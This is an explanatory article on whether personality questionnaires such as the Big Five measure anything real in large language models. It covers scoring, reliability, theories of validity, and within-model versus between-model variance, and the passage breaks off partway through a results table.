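# Whether Personality Is a Meaningful Construct for Language Models

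## What is personality, and how is it measured in a language model?

In psychology, personality means the characteristic ways of thinking, feeling and behaving that distinguish people from one another. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires on which people describe themselves. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have reported scores for extraversion, agreeableness and other traits. They disagree about what the scores measure, which could be something lasting about the model, the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to present, a blend of the many characters a model can imitate, or only habits of wording.

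### Traits and states

A trait is a relatively stable tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way across situations. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a module of an online psychology textbook, gives three criteria: people with a trait behave somewhat consistently from one situation to the next, continue to do so over the years, and differ from other people in that behavior. Talkativeness meets these criteria, but speaking does not, because nearly everyone speaks. The last criterion also applies to chatbots. If all of them were equally polite, politeness could not distinguish one from another.

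A state is what someone feels or does at a given moment. Hopkins Guides' *Personality*, a medical reference entry, uses two patients to show how states differ from traits. An even-tempered person who panics during a heart attack is in an anxious state, while someone who rushes to the emergency department with every ache may have anxiety as a trait. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary personality states is between people. The rest is within each person, from one moment to another. A language model whose answers change with the conversation could therefore still have traits, as people do, if something stable remains once the changes average out.

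### The Big Five and how a questionnaire is scored

The Big Five, the most common description of human personality, began with a study of dictionary words. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English words that describe people, assuming that the language would have a word for any important difference between them. Later researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical method that summarizes many correlated answers with a few latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that would explain the correlations. For example, if people who call themselves friendly also tend to call themselves sociable, one dimension can cover both words. This work produced five broad dimensions, each a continuous scale on which most people fall near the middle.

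An item is one statement in a questionnaire. The items below come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection that many studies of language models use. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates a low level of the trait.

| Dimension | A high scorer is, for example | Forward item | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
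| Conscientiousness | organized, hardworking | Get chores done right away | Leave my belongings around |
| Extraversion | talkative, sociable | Start conversations | Keep in the background |
| Agreeableness | good-natured, helpful | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
| Neuroticism | insecure, prone to worry | Worry about things | Am relaxed most of the time |

Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Under the IPIP scoring rule, these answers are scored from 1 to 5 for forward items and from 5 to 1 for reverse-keyed items. The trait score is the sum of the item scores, or their mean to keep it on the 1-to-5 scale.

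Reverse-keyed items guard against response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content. A person who marks every item "very accurate" gains points on the forward-keyed items and loses them on the reverse-keyed ones.

Before trusting a scale, psychologists check its reliability, the share of variation in scores that is systematic rather than random. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, for *k* items with a mean correlation of *r* between pairs of items (after reverse scoring), it is

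α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

Ten items with a mean correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.81. Longer scales are more reliable because random errors in single answers tend to cancel. But a high alpha only shows that the answers correlate with one another, and a shared response bias can also produce that correlation when most items are keyed in the same direction. Validity, whether the test measures what it is said to measure, is a separate question, and psychologists have rival theories of it.

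### Giving the test to a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train a base model only to make these predictions, using very large amounts of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own output. This training also gives the assistant a recognizable character, usually courteous and helpful, called the assistant persona.

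Testing a base model is very different in practice from testing a post-trained one. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave questionnaire items to base models, which tended to continue with more questions instead of answering. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of questions, but it can't be scored. Most studies therefore use post-trained models.

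The researcher then writes a prompt. For a chatbot, it often begins with a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used the system prompt to tell each of 56 post-trained models to act as a respondent and output exactly one of the permitted answers. The item and the rating scale come after the system prompt. Some researchers also add a character. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) put a short biography before each item, such as one about an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, and asked the model to respond in a way that matched it.

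Such details of presentation hardly matter for people, and the IPIP's guidance is that users may choose almost any format and any order of items. Models have been more sensitive to them. Gupta and colleagues took three wordings from earlier studies, one with lettered options, one with numbered options and one with only a request for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models (open models from Meta) produced clearly different trait scores under the three wordings, although the questions meant the same. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones, but it explains why careful studies vary the prompt.

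Researchers also choose whether to present the items one at a time or as a whole list. If each item gets a fresh context, the model cannot see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit them. Meyer and colleagues used this as their standard condition. Presenting the whole list costs less and is closer to what a human respondent sees, but the model can leave many items in a long list unanswered. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers to a single request with 120 items. The researchers then sent the items in groups of 20.

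*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait as the number of questions in a prompt rose. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers inferred that the models adjust their answers when the context looks like an evaluation. A single item in a fresh context offers fewer clues, so asking items one at a time may not measure quite the same thing as asking them together.

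Researchers also have two main ways to obtain an answer. They can let the model generate one, either by sampling at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). Or they can skip generation and read off the probability of each permitted answer, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, taking the highest-ranking option as the model's choice. If a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the answer 5 and 0.25 to the answer 1, greedy decoding returns 5 every time. Repeated sampling returns a mixture of fives and ones with a mean of 4, which the model would never give as an answer.

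Researchers then score the answers with the key used for humans. One run of the questionnaire gives one score per trait, like one respondent's results, which is not enough to compute alpha. Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent and so studied between-model variance, the variation in scores that comes from differences between language models. Serapio-García and colleagues ran each model through 1,250 combinations of biographies and instructions, which produces within-model variance, the variation in one model's scores across samples, prompts or situations. The two designs can give different alphas because the first is based on differences among models and the second on differences among prompts to the same model.

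### From four answers to a score

Take four IPIP agreeableness items and an invented chatbot that answers each one in a fresh context.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathize with others' feelings | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Take time out for others | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Insult people | reverse | 1 | 5 |
| Am not really interested in others | reverse | 2 | 4 |

The points add up to 18 out of a possible 20, a high agreeableness score with a mean of 4.5. A chatbot that answered 5 to all four items would get 5, 5, 1 and 1, for a mean of 3. On the full ten-item scale, which has six forward and four reverse-keyed items, answering 5 every time would give a mean of 3.4. That score looks ordinary, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether the content of the items had any effect on the answers.

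### Four readings of the same score

If the chatbot also scores 4.5 on the full scale, and scores about the same when the researcher repeats the test, the score could still mean several things.

The 4.5 score may describe a disposition of the model, which is a tendency to respond in a given way under certain conditions. The model has this tendency even when those conditions are absent. An agreeable model in this sense would endorse kind statements about itself and also be considerate in a negotiation or a code review, and some of this would persist when it played other roles. Serapio-García and colleagues caution that a model can give agreeable answers that form no consistent pattern across the questionnaire, and that even consistent answers may not predict agreeable behavior in other tasks. Anyone who interprets the score as a disposition therefore needs evidence from outside the questionnaire.

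The score may instead describe the assistant persona. On this reading, the chatbot describes itself as sympathetic because post-training taught it to speak as a sympathetic assistant. If so, the score should drop sharply when the system prompt assigns a ruder character, and the base model should show no particular agreeableness. This reading overlaps with the previous one, since a model that reliably presents a persona has a disposition to present it. The dispute is over whether the model is agreeable apart from that persona.

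The drift towards desirable answers on longer lists fits the persona reading fairly well. The results of *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fit it too. The paper measured how far instructions moved the Big Five scores of nine instruction-following models in the desirable direction. The shift was large on ordinary rating scales and much smaller when the models had to choose between statements of similar desirability. Still, people also flatter themselves on questionnaires, and psychologists do not conclude from this that people have no traits. The finding does suggest that an agreeableness score of 4.5 on a rating scale probably overstates whatever agreeableness the model has.

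A third possibility is that 4.5 is an average over simulated characters. A simulated character is a speaker or agent whose behavior the model produces in text, given a context. The training text contains the words of many people, so if a prompt leaves open who is speaking, the answer probabilities may combine the replies of many possible speakers. The model with 0.75 on one end of the scale and 0.25 on the other might be combining the replies of kind and unkind speakers, although uncertainty about the item could produce the same numbers. On this view, the score is more like a poll than a self-portrait, and a prompt that makes different speakers likely will change it. Gupta and colleagues made a similar criticism of the method of Serapio-García and colleagues, which they likened to asking one person to play many people, take the test as each of them, and then declare the test reliable.

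Finally, the score may come from text statistics, meaning regularities in language and in the answer format, with no stable character behind them. "Very accurate" may simply be a likely continuation after a kind statement in the first person, or the model may favor whichever option is labeled A. For some early base models this is clearly the best explanation. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate" for almost 99 percent of items, yet its openness score was 3.38, close to the human mean of 3.44. Only the standard deviation revealed the problem. It was 1.97, against 1.13 for people, because nearly every item had scored either 5 or 1. Post-training has not entirely removed the problem, since five of the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues gave the same answer to all 300 items. The invented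 chatbot's answers do depend on the content of the items, since it accepts sympathy and rejects insults, but learned associations between words could produce that pattern too.

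## When is a trait real, and when does a test measure it?

A questionnaire score of 4.5 is consistent with all four readings, so choosing between them requires an account of what a trait is and how it must be connected to a test score for the test to measure it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts, which set very different standards for claiming that a language model is agreeable.

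### Summaries, dispositions and causes

The least demanding account treats a trait as a summary of past behavior. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, argued that "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary has performed many arrogant acts over some period, relative to a norm. If observers follow two people for a week and count their dominant acts, the person with the higher count is more dominant, and the observers can expect the difference to continue. But the trait does not explain the acts. On this account, saying that someone took charge after an accident because she is dominant only classifies what she did as a dominant act.

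Buss and Craik also had to find out which acts count as examples of a trait. They asked undergraduates to name things that the most dominant, agreeable or aloof people they knew had done, assembled 100 acts for each of six traits, and asked panels of judges to rate how good an example each act was. The ratings were least consistent for agreeableness. Average agreement between judges was only 0.12, against 0.44 for quarrelsomeness, and the combined ratings had an alpha of 0.77, while every other trait reached at least 0.95. Judges rated readily doing the dishes after dinner as a good example of agreeableness and arriving on time for a meeting as a marginal one.

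In *Acts and dispositions*, Angleitner and Demtröder (1988) ran a German replication with the same six traits and found that many acts were highly typical of more than one. A count of agreeable acts may therefore partly measure other traits. Some evidence does favor counting acts. *Culture and the Behavioral Manifestations of Traits* reports that combined scores for acts had a structure resembling the Big Five in both cultures it compared.

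On this account, a language model is agreeable if records of its conversations show more considerate acts than some norm, presumably the rate among other models. The main objection is that a model's acts depend heavily on what its users ask for. A model will produce more considerate replies when answering customer complaints than when writing dialogue for villains, even though the model hasn't changed. A defender could reply that observers should put every model through the same conversations before counting. That would make the comparison fair, but the count would then describe what the models do under conditions the researcher chose, which is close to describing their dispositions.

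A glass can be brittle without ever breaking. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), took such statements to be about what would happen under certain conditions. Calling the glass brittle means that it would shatter if struck, and Ryle saw no need to add a hidden event inside it. Gordon Allport, one of the two psychologists who collected trait words in 1936, is by contrast usually read as a realist about traits, because he located them in the nervous system and thought that a trait leads a person to treat many different situations as equivalent. In a language model, the counterpart would be some internal structure that leads it to respond in a similarly considerate way to a rude customer, a beginner's mistake and a lost argument.

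Allport's position is close to the view that a trait is the internal cause of the behavior. Philosophers disagree about this even for glass. As Buss and Craik recount, D. M. Armstrong identified brittleness with a kind of bonding between molecules, whereas Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that a disposition has no causal role of its own. Buss and Craik followed O'Shaughnessy and treated mapping regularities and explaining them as separate tasks. The table shows their two examples and adds a column for a language model, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

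| | Glass | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | brittleness | dominance | agreeableness |
| Manifestation | shattering | taking charge after an accident | replying considerately to a rude message |
| Causal account | molecular structure | genes, social roles | weights |

If traits are causes, "this model is agreeable" is true only if one internal factor produces considerate behavior across many situations. It isn't enough for the model's considerate replies to have some internal cause, because the weights play a part in everything it does. The statement would be false if training had produced politeness, patience and generosity separately, with nothing in common between them. A common objection is that such explanations are circular, because psychologists infer the cause from the same behavior they use it to explain. This objection is hard to answer for people, but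 with a language model, researchers can look for the factor inside the network, change it and see whether the behavior changes.

### Why dispositions come cheap

Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, and after that the input text alone determines how probable each next token is. The model therefore has some tendency for every prompt, including prompts nobody will ever send. Showing that a model has dispositions is a minor finding, because an untrained network with random weights has them too, as does GPT-NeoX-20B, the early base model that accepted almost every questionnaire item.

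It would be a finding if a few dimensions could summarize these tendencies and predict new ones. Suppose a researcher has 50 models and 1,000 situations in which a reply can be more or less considerate. There are 50,000 tendencies to describe, one for each model in each situation. If a single dimension of agreeableness accounts for most of the differences between the models, then approximately

*t*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ

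where *t*ᵢⱼ is how considerate model *i* tends to be in situation *j*, *μ*ⱼ is the average for that situation, *θ*ᵢ is the model's agreeableness, and *λ*ⱼ is how much agreeableness matters in that situation. This description needs only 2,050 numbers. It also makes predictions. The researcher can estimate *θ* for a new model from 100 of the situations and use it to predict the other 900. If the predictions are no better than the averages *μ*ⱼ, the model has 1,000 definite tendencies but no agreeableness worth the name.

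On the dispositional account, then, calling a model agreeable should mean that it has a high value on a dimension that predicts its behavior in this way. The four readings differ on when these predictions should fail. If scores come from text statistics, the predictions should fail when the researcher changes the wording or the answer format. If scores come from the assistant persona, the predictions should hold in ordinary use but fail when the model plays someone else.

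The result depends on which situations the researcher includes, and prediction is a matter of degree. Both problems also apply to research on people, and psychologists still find traits useful. The researcher can reduce the first problem by choosing the situations before seeing any results.

### The reflective measurement model

Psychologists use almost the same equation for questionnaires. In the reflective model, the standard model of psychological measurement, the answer to an item is

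*x* = *λθ* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer, measured from the item's average, and *θ* is the respondent's position on the latent variable. The loading *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on *θ*, and *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer. Each item has its own *λ* and *ε*, but all the items share *θ*.

The answers correlate because they share *θ*. Suppose two items each have a loading of 0.55, and *θ* and the answers are each scaled to a variance of 1. If the *ε* terms are unrelated to each other and to *θ*, the correlation between the items is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30.

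Now consider only respondents with exactly the same *θ*. Among them the two items should not be related at all, because the one thing that the items had in common no longer varies. This is the principle of local independence:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *θ*) = *P*(*x*₁ | *θ*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *θ*)

If a correlation remains, the items share something besides *θ*, and response bias is an obvious possible cause. Models that tend to agree with everything will agree with both "Sympathize with others' feelings" and "Insult people", which differences in agreeableness cannot explain.

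Even when the reflective model fits the data well, *θ* may not exist. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) describe a demonstration in which a researcher treated the results of people's coin tosses as answers to test items, and the data fitted a standard measurement model perfectly. They also point out that the covariances used in factor analysis cannot distinguish five continuous dimensions of personality from six discrete types of person.

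They nevertheless argue that the reflective model makes sense as a model of measurement only if *θ* exists independently of the test. One reason is that the equation derives differences in answers from differences in *θ*. Another is that the statistical theory allows a test to rank John above Jane in intelligence when Jane is in fact more intelligent, which is possible only if there is a true ranking apart from the test's. If *θ* were only another name for the total score, such a mistake would be impossible, and any change to the items would change what the test measures. A researcher who calls a language model's score an estimate of its agreeableness therefore assumes that the model's agreeableness exists independently of the test.

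A constructivist would reply that *θ* is a useful fiction and that a model only needs to fit the data. Borsboom and colleagues admit that they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation, not that it is the only possible one. But they point out that two models with different numbers of latent variables sometimes fit the same data equally well, and someone who cares only about fit then has no basis for calling one true and the other false.

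### What θ would have to be in a language model

If *θ* exists, it must be some specific thing. It could be a lasting property of the weights that differs between models, perhaps one set by post-training. Differences in this property would then cause differences in scores. Borsboom and colleagues accept such causal claims about differences between people, but they reject the claim that one person's *θ* caused that person's answers. In the standard model, each person's *θ* is a constant, and a constant cannot explain variation. They argue that "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" only compares Einstein with other people, and is not a statement about his mind. In the same way, "the chatbot answered 5 because it is agreeable" would properly mean that a less agreeable chatbot would probably have given a lower answer.

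They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes make Einstein taller, so he can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Height therefore works the same way within one person as between people, but nobody has shown that intelligence does. In steering experiments, researchers change a model's internal activity directly, looking for something that does for its agreeableness what the shoes do for height.

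Alternatively, *θ* could be an internal state that the prompt sets and that changes with the character. Such a state could make a single model's answers vary, but it would belong to the character or the conversation unless its usual level also differed between models.

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect. To make sense of the probability that a particular person gives a particular answer, test theorists have imagined asking that person the same question many times and brainwashing them in between. With a language model, a researcher only has to open a fresh context. But if the model, prompt and settings are all fixed, answers sampled in separate contexts are independent of one another, so there is no correlation between items for *θ* to explain. Correlations appear when the researcher changes the model, the prompt or the character, and *θ* must be some property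 that changes along with them. A factor analysis across models and a factor analysis across prompts may therefore identify different properties, even when researchers call both of them agreeableness.

### The causal theory of validity

A year later, *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) made this realism part of the definition of validity. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. By this definition, a mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

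A questionnaire could fail to measure agreeableness in language models in two ways. The models might have no such attribute, or they might have it but their scores vary for other reasons, such as a preference for the option labeled A. In the second case, the claim "This model is agreeable" could still be true, because its truth depends on the model and not on the questionnaire.

A questionnaire can be valid in this sense even if the persona reading is correct. If developers have trained some assistants to be more agreeable than others, and these differences cause the differences in scores, the questionnaire is valid for the persona's agreeableness. It may still not measure anything that persists when the model plays another character. If the scores come only from text statistics, the questionnaire is not valid for agreeableness at all.

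Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025), in *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, compared the latent structure of answers from people and from three language models on two established personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the constructs may not exist in the models. The second conclusion is harder to support, because psychologists chose the items for how well they capture differences among people, and the items could miss an attribute in which models differ. The result is evidence against reading a model's score as a measure of the disposition the test measures in people. It does not decide between the other three readings, since a trained persona, a mixture of characters and habits of wording could each produce a structure unlike the human one.

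The most common complaint about the causal theory is that it is too strict. Psychologists rarely know how an attribute produces answers to a questionnaire, and for many personality traits they still debate whether the attribute exists, so they could hardly ever call a personality test valid. Supporters can reply that the theory defines validity but not how to establish it, so a test may be valid long before anyone has good evidence that it is. This reply is reasonable, but researchers who want to call a questionnaire valid for language models still need most of the evidence that the attribute exists in the models and produces their answers.

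### Constructs in a network of laws

The most influential older account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), requires less. Cronbach and Meehl held that to say what a construct is, a scientist must state the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. These laws connect constructs with each other, constructs with observations, and observations with each other. They may be statistical, but at least some must involve things people can observe.

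In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, an imaginary test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation alone does not show what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl then add more results, including correlations of 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The test has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, so it probably does not measure academic ambition. Together, these results make it reasonable to say that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

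On this account, we could accept the claim "This model is agreeable" if agreeableness scores had a similar set of connections. For example, models with high scores should make more concessions in negotiations and write gentler code reviews, and their scores should not simply reflect greater factual knowledge or a preference for certain answer labels. Cronbach and Meehl thought that scientists adopt constructs without ever demonstrating that they are correct, so this evidence would make the claim acceptable rather than proven.

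Their account also helps answer whether people and language models could have the same trait. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in entirely different ways, but they call both "temperature" because both measurements have the same place in physical theory. By the same reasoning, psychologists could use the word "agreeableness" for people and for models even if each needed its own test, provided that the surrounding laws were similar. Giving both the same questionnaire does not make the laws similar. Psychologists can measure how much a person's palms sweat or question the person's fraternity brothers, but they can do neither with a language model, so researchers would have to build much of the network again from new observations.

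The main objection is that networks of psychological laws are too loose to single out one construct. Several different attributes could fit the same network, and a test could show all the expected correlations without the attribute causing the scores. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychology works with crude laws and that nobody will know precisely what anxiety is until all the laws about it are known. They replied that good concepts often begin this way. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more regular results, and eventually explained both with a theory of moving particles. The concept of agreeableness in language models is at best as crude as the concept of temperature was when people judged it by touch, and it may not develop as successfully.

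### Validity as an argument

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treated validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of test scores. The 1999 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* took a similar position. Under Kane's approach, a person who wants to use a test must write down each inference that leads from the answers to the conclusion, then look for evidence on the weakest ones.

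Suppose a company wants to use a questionnaire to choose a chatbot for handling complaints. It has to assume that the scoring key makes sense for chatbots, that other items and prompts would give similar scores, and that chatbots with high scores treat customers considerately. If the evidence supports these assumptions, the company can call a chatbot "agreeable" and mean that it will probably be considerate to people who complain.

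A realist will object that the company could justify using the test even if agreeableness were not a real attribute. Kane's supporters can answer that the decision does not depend on whether agreeableness exists, and that writing out the inferences shows exactly where evidence is missing. Both sides have a point, but the company's argument does little to help us choose between the four readings. A considerate disposition and a well-trained persona would serve its customers equally well, as long as nobody persuades the chatbot to play a different character.

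### Composites and clusters

The remaining two accounts do without a hidden cause that all the items share. In a formative construct, the score is built from its indicators, so the equation runs the other way:

*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ζ*

where *η* is the construct, each *γ* is the weight of one indicator, and *ζ* is a remainder. Borsboom and colleagues give socioeconomic status as an example. A raise in salary improves a person's status, but a rise in status does not cause the raise. The indicators do not even have to correlate. A researcher could define a model's agreeableness as a weighted total of its politeness, patience and generosity, and "this model is agreeable" would then be true whenever the total was high enough.

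This makes the statement easy to establish but does not show why the total matters, since another researcher could choose other ingredients or weights. The usual justification for a composite is that it predicts something. Researchers can test whether socioeconomic status acts as a single variable in predicting health, and they could test in the same way whether a composite for agreeableness predicts complaints from users. A formative construct also fits the view that a score is an average over simulated characters. Such an average can be informative even if none of the characters resembles it, but it does not cause what any of them says.

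*Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the components of a trait affect one another directly. On the usual view, extraversion causes people to like both parties and other people. Cramer and colleagues link the two directly, since someone who doesn't like people will probably not like parties. On their view, the trait is the cluster of connected feelings, thoughts and behaviors. A language model would then be agreeable if its considerate tendencies strengthened one another.

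Wilt, Condon and colleagues (2012), in *Fundamental Questions in Personality*, agreed that psychologists should not treat statistical factors as real things. But they objected that biological systems could be a common cause of the components, and that there were not yet adequate methods for testing network models against data. Statisticians have since written software that estimates personality networks, which partly answers the second objection. However, an estimated link between two items only describes how they vary together and does not show that one affects the other.

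For language models, whether components can interact depends on the test format. They cannot when each item gets a fresh context, so if agreeableness items still correlate across models, the explanation must be something else, such as a common cause, the similar meanings of the items, or training in which learning to be patient also made a model more generous. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so an apology in one reply can make a concession in the next more likely. The resulting cluster of considerate behavior could be quite stable, but only while the conversation stays in context. It therefore looks more like a property of a simulated character or the assistant persona than a lasting trait of the model.

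## Can sampled outputs or prompted characters stand in for a group of people?

Psychologists found the Big Five by testing many people once each and studying how the answers varied between people. A researcher who tests one chatbot once gets a single row of answers, and no statistical method can find a dimension in a single row. To get more rows, the researcher can ask the chatbot again, reword the questions, have it play different characters, or test other chatbots. Each method produces a spreadsheet that looks like one from a human study, but what a row represents depends on the method, and two traits that rise together in one spreadsheet can move in opposite directions in another.

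### Differences between people and changes within one person

This problem is older than language models. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) that findings about how people differ from one another do not carry over to what happens within one person unless a condition called ergodicity holds. He took the idea from thermodynamics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) breaks it into two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning they are the same for everyone. If both hold, following one person for a thousand days gives the same statistics as testing a thousand people on one day.

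Psychological processes rarely meet these requirements. People learning calculus become less frustrated as they improve, so their frustration is not stationary. Hamaker and Schuurman also give an example, based on a 1993 study, of schoolchildren who feel in control of their work. Some then put in more effort, while others relax. In another, hypothetical example, everyone feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more on a given evening are more anxious than those who drink less. A researcher with data from only that evening might conclude that alcohol makes people anxious.

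Homogeneity is a very strict requirement because it includes individuals having the same average. If some people are more extraverted than others year after year, extraversion is not ergodic. Any lasting trait that distinguishes people therefore violates ergodicity, as would any that distinguishes language models. Traits can still exist, but researchers have to check whether answers vary together in the same way within individuals as they do between them. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009), Molenaar and Campbell concluded that psychologists should study variation within individuals directly where the ergodic conditions fail.

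Borsboom and colleagues made a related argument in their 2003 article on latent variables. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.70 probability of solving a test item. This could mean that each of them has a 70 percent chance of solving it, or that 70 percent of them would always solve it and the rest never would. One round of testing gives the same data in both cases. To draw conclusions about John himself, a psychologist has to assume that the measurement model has the same form within each person as between people. This assumption, called local homogeneity, does not follow from the model's fit to group data.

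Molenaar and his coworkers showed that a model can fit a group's data very well even when most of the individuals have a different structure. They simulated people whose answers depended on different numbers of latent variables, and a model with only one or two still fitted the group's data. Borsboom and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in real personality data, from a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf in which the structure of the five factors within individuals differed substantially from the structure between them.

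Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited this argument with making clear what strong assumptions latent variable models require. If Weinberger is right, researchers who call agreeableness a cause of a language model's answers need evidence of a cause operating inside that model, which comparisons with other models can't provide.

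### One set of answers, three correlations

An invented example shows how much the choice of rows matters. Suppose a researcher scores the replies of three models for talkativeness and warmth on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model gives two replies, one that is a point more talkative and a point less warm than the model's own average, and one that is a point less talkative and a point warmer.

| Model | Average (talkativeness, warmth) | First reply | Second reply |
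|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (3, 3) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| C | (4, 4) | (5, 3) | (3, 5) |

Across the three averages, talkativeness and warmth have a correlation of +1, because the more talkative models are also the warmer ones. Within each model the correlation is −1. If the researcher pools all six replies, it is −0.2. This follows from a general rule for covariance, the measure of joint variation from which correlations are calculated:

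total covariance = covariance between models + average covariance within models

The averages have a covariance of 2/3 and the replies within each model have a covariance of −1, so the total covariance is −1/3. Each trait's total variance is likewise 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. Dividing −1/3 by 5/3 gives a correlation of −0.2.

All three correlations are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the one needed for choosing a model, and the second is the one needed for judging whether a chatty reply from model B is likely to be warm. The pooled correlation describes neither relationship, and it depends on how far apart the models' averages are. If the averages were (2, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 6), it would be about +0.45, even though nothing within any model had changed. Factor analysis starts from correlations like these, so pooling different kinds of rows may produce a dimension that exists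 neither between models nor within them.

### What the rows represent

| Source of variation | One row is | The rows represent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | one run of the same model with the same prompt | the answers this model could give to this prompt |
| Rewording | one version of the instructions or items | the wordings a researcher could reasonably have used |
| Prompted characters | one description of a character | the characters in the researcher's collection, as this model plays them |
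| Different models | one model | language models like those in the study |

Only the last design is set up like an ordinary personality study, with one individual per row of data, and several researchers have now used it to compare many models.

Repeated samples from a model lack the features that make a record of one person over time informative. A person's bad mood on Monday can last into Tuesday, and people learn, age and remember what they said last time. When the weights are fixed and each run starts with a fresh context, nothing carries over between runs, so a researcher could shuffle them without losing any information. The process is stationary only because nothing in the model can change. A long conversation is closer to a human time series because earlier replies affect later ones, but the series can't continue past the end of the context.

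For models, however, repeated runs can resolve the ambiguity in the example of John's test item. If 70 percent of the answers from a set of models are "agree", a researcher can run each model many times to see whether every model agrees 70 percent of the time or some always agree and others never do.

*Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* recommends stating a theory formally to work out which patterns it predicts within and between individuals. Even an informal statement of the theory shows which study design tests which interpretation of a score. Rewording the questions tests whether the score reflects text statistics, and prompting the model to play different characters tests whether the score follows the character. If the score reflects a disposition of the model, the model should still differ from other models under both kinds of change.

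### Sampling one model hundreds of times

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population. They recruited 401 people in Britain and ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 401 times each to match. After exclusions, they had 365 people and between 387 and 401 usable runs per model. The people and the models answered two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 has 60 items on honesty-humility and five other traits that roughly resemble the Big Five. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on traits such as sadistic cruelty. The models received all the items in one prompt. To vary the models' answers, the researchers changed the temperature between 0 and 1. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to appear.

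GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the other two models' answers also failed a standard check of whether the items share enough variance to analyze. Human answers to the HEXACO-60 fitted its published six-trait structure only moderately well, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.75, where 1 is the best value. The same analysis produced impossible correlations greater than 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and never reached a solution for GPT-4.

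The researchers then looked for any structure in the answers. In the human data, the items mostly fell into the expected groups, with one extra factor. For both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they belonged to. To check that the varying temperature had not caused this, the researchers collected another 401 runs at each of ten fixed temperatures, and again found no sensible structure. The reverse-keyed factor suggests that the runs differed mainly in how the models handled a type of wording, which favors the text-statistics reading of that variation.

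The researchers also calculated how honesty-humility correlated with each dark trait. People who score high on honesty-humility tend to score low on the dark traits.

| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
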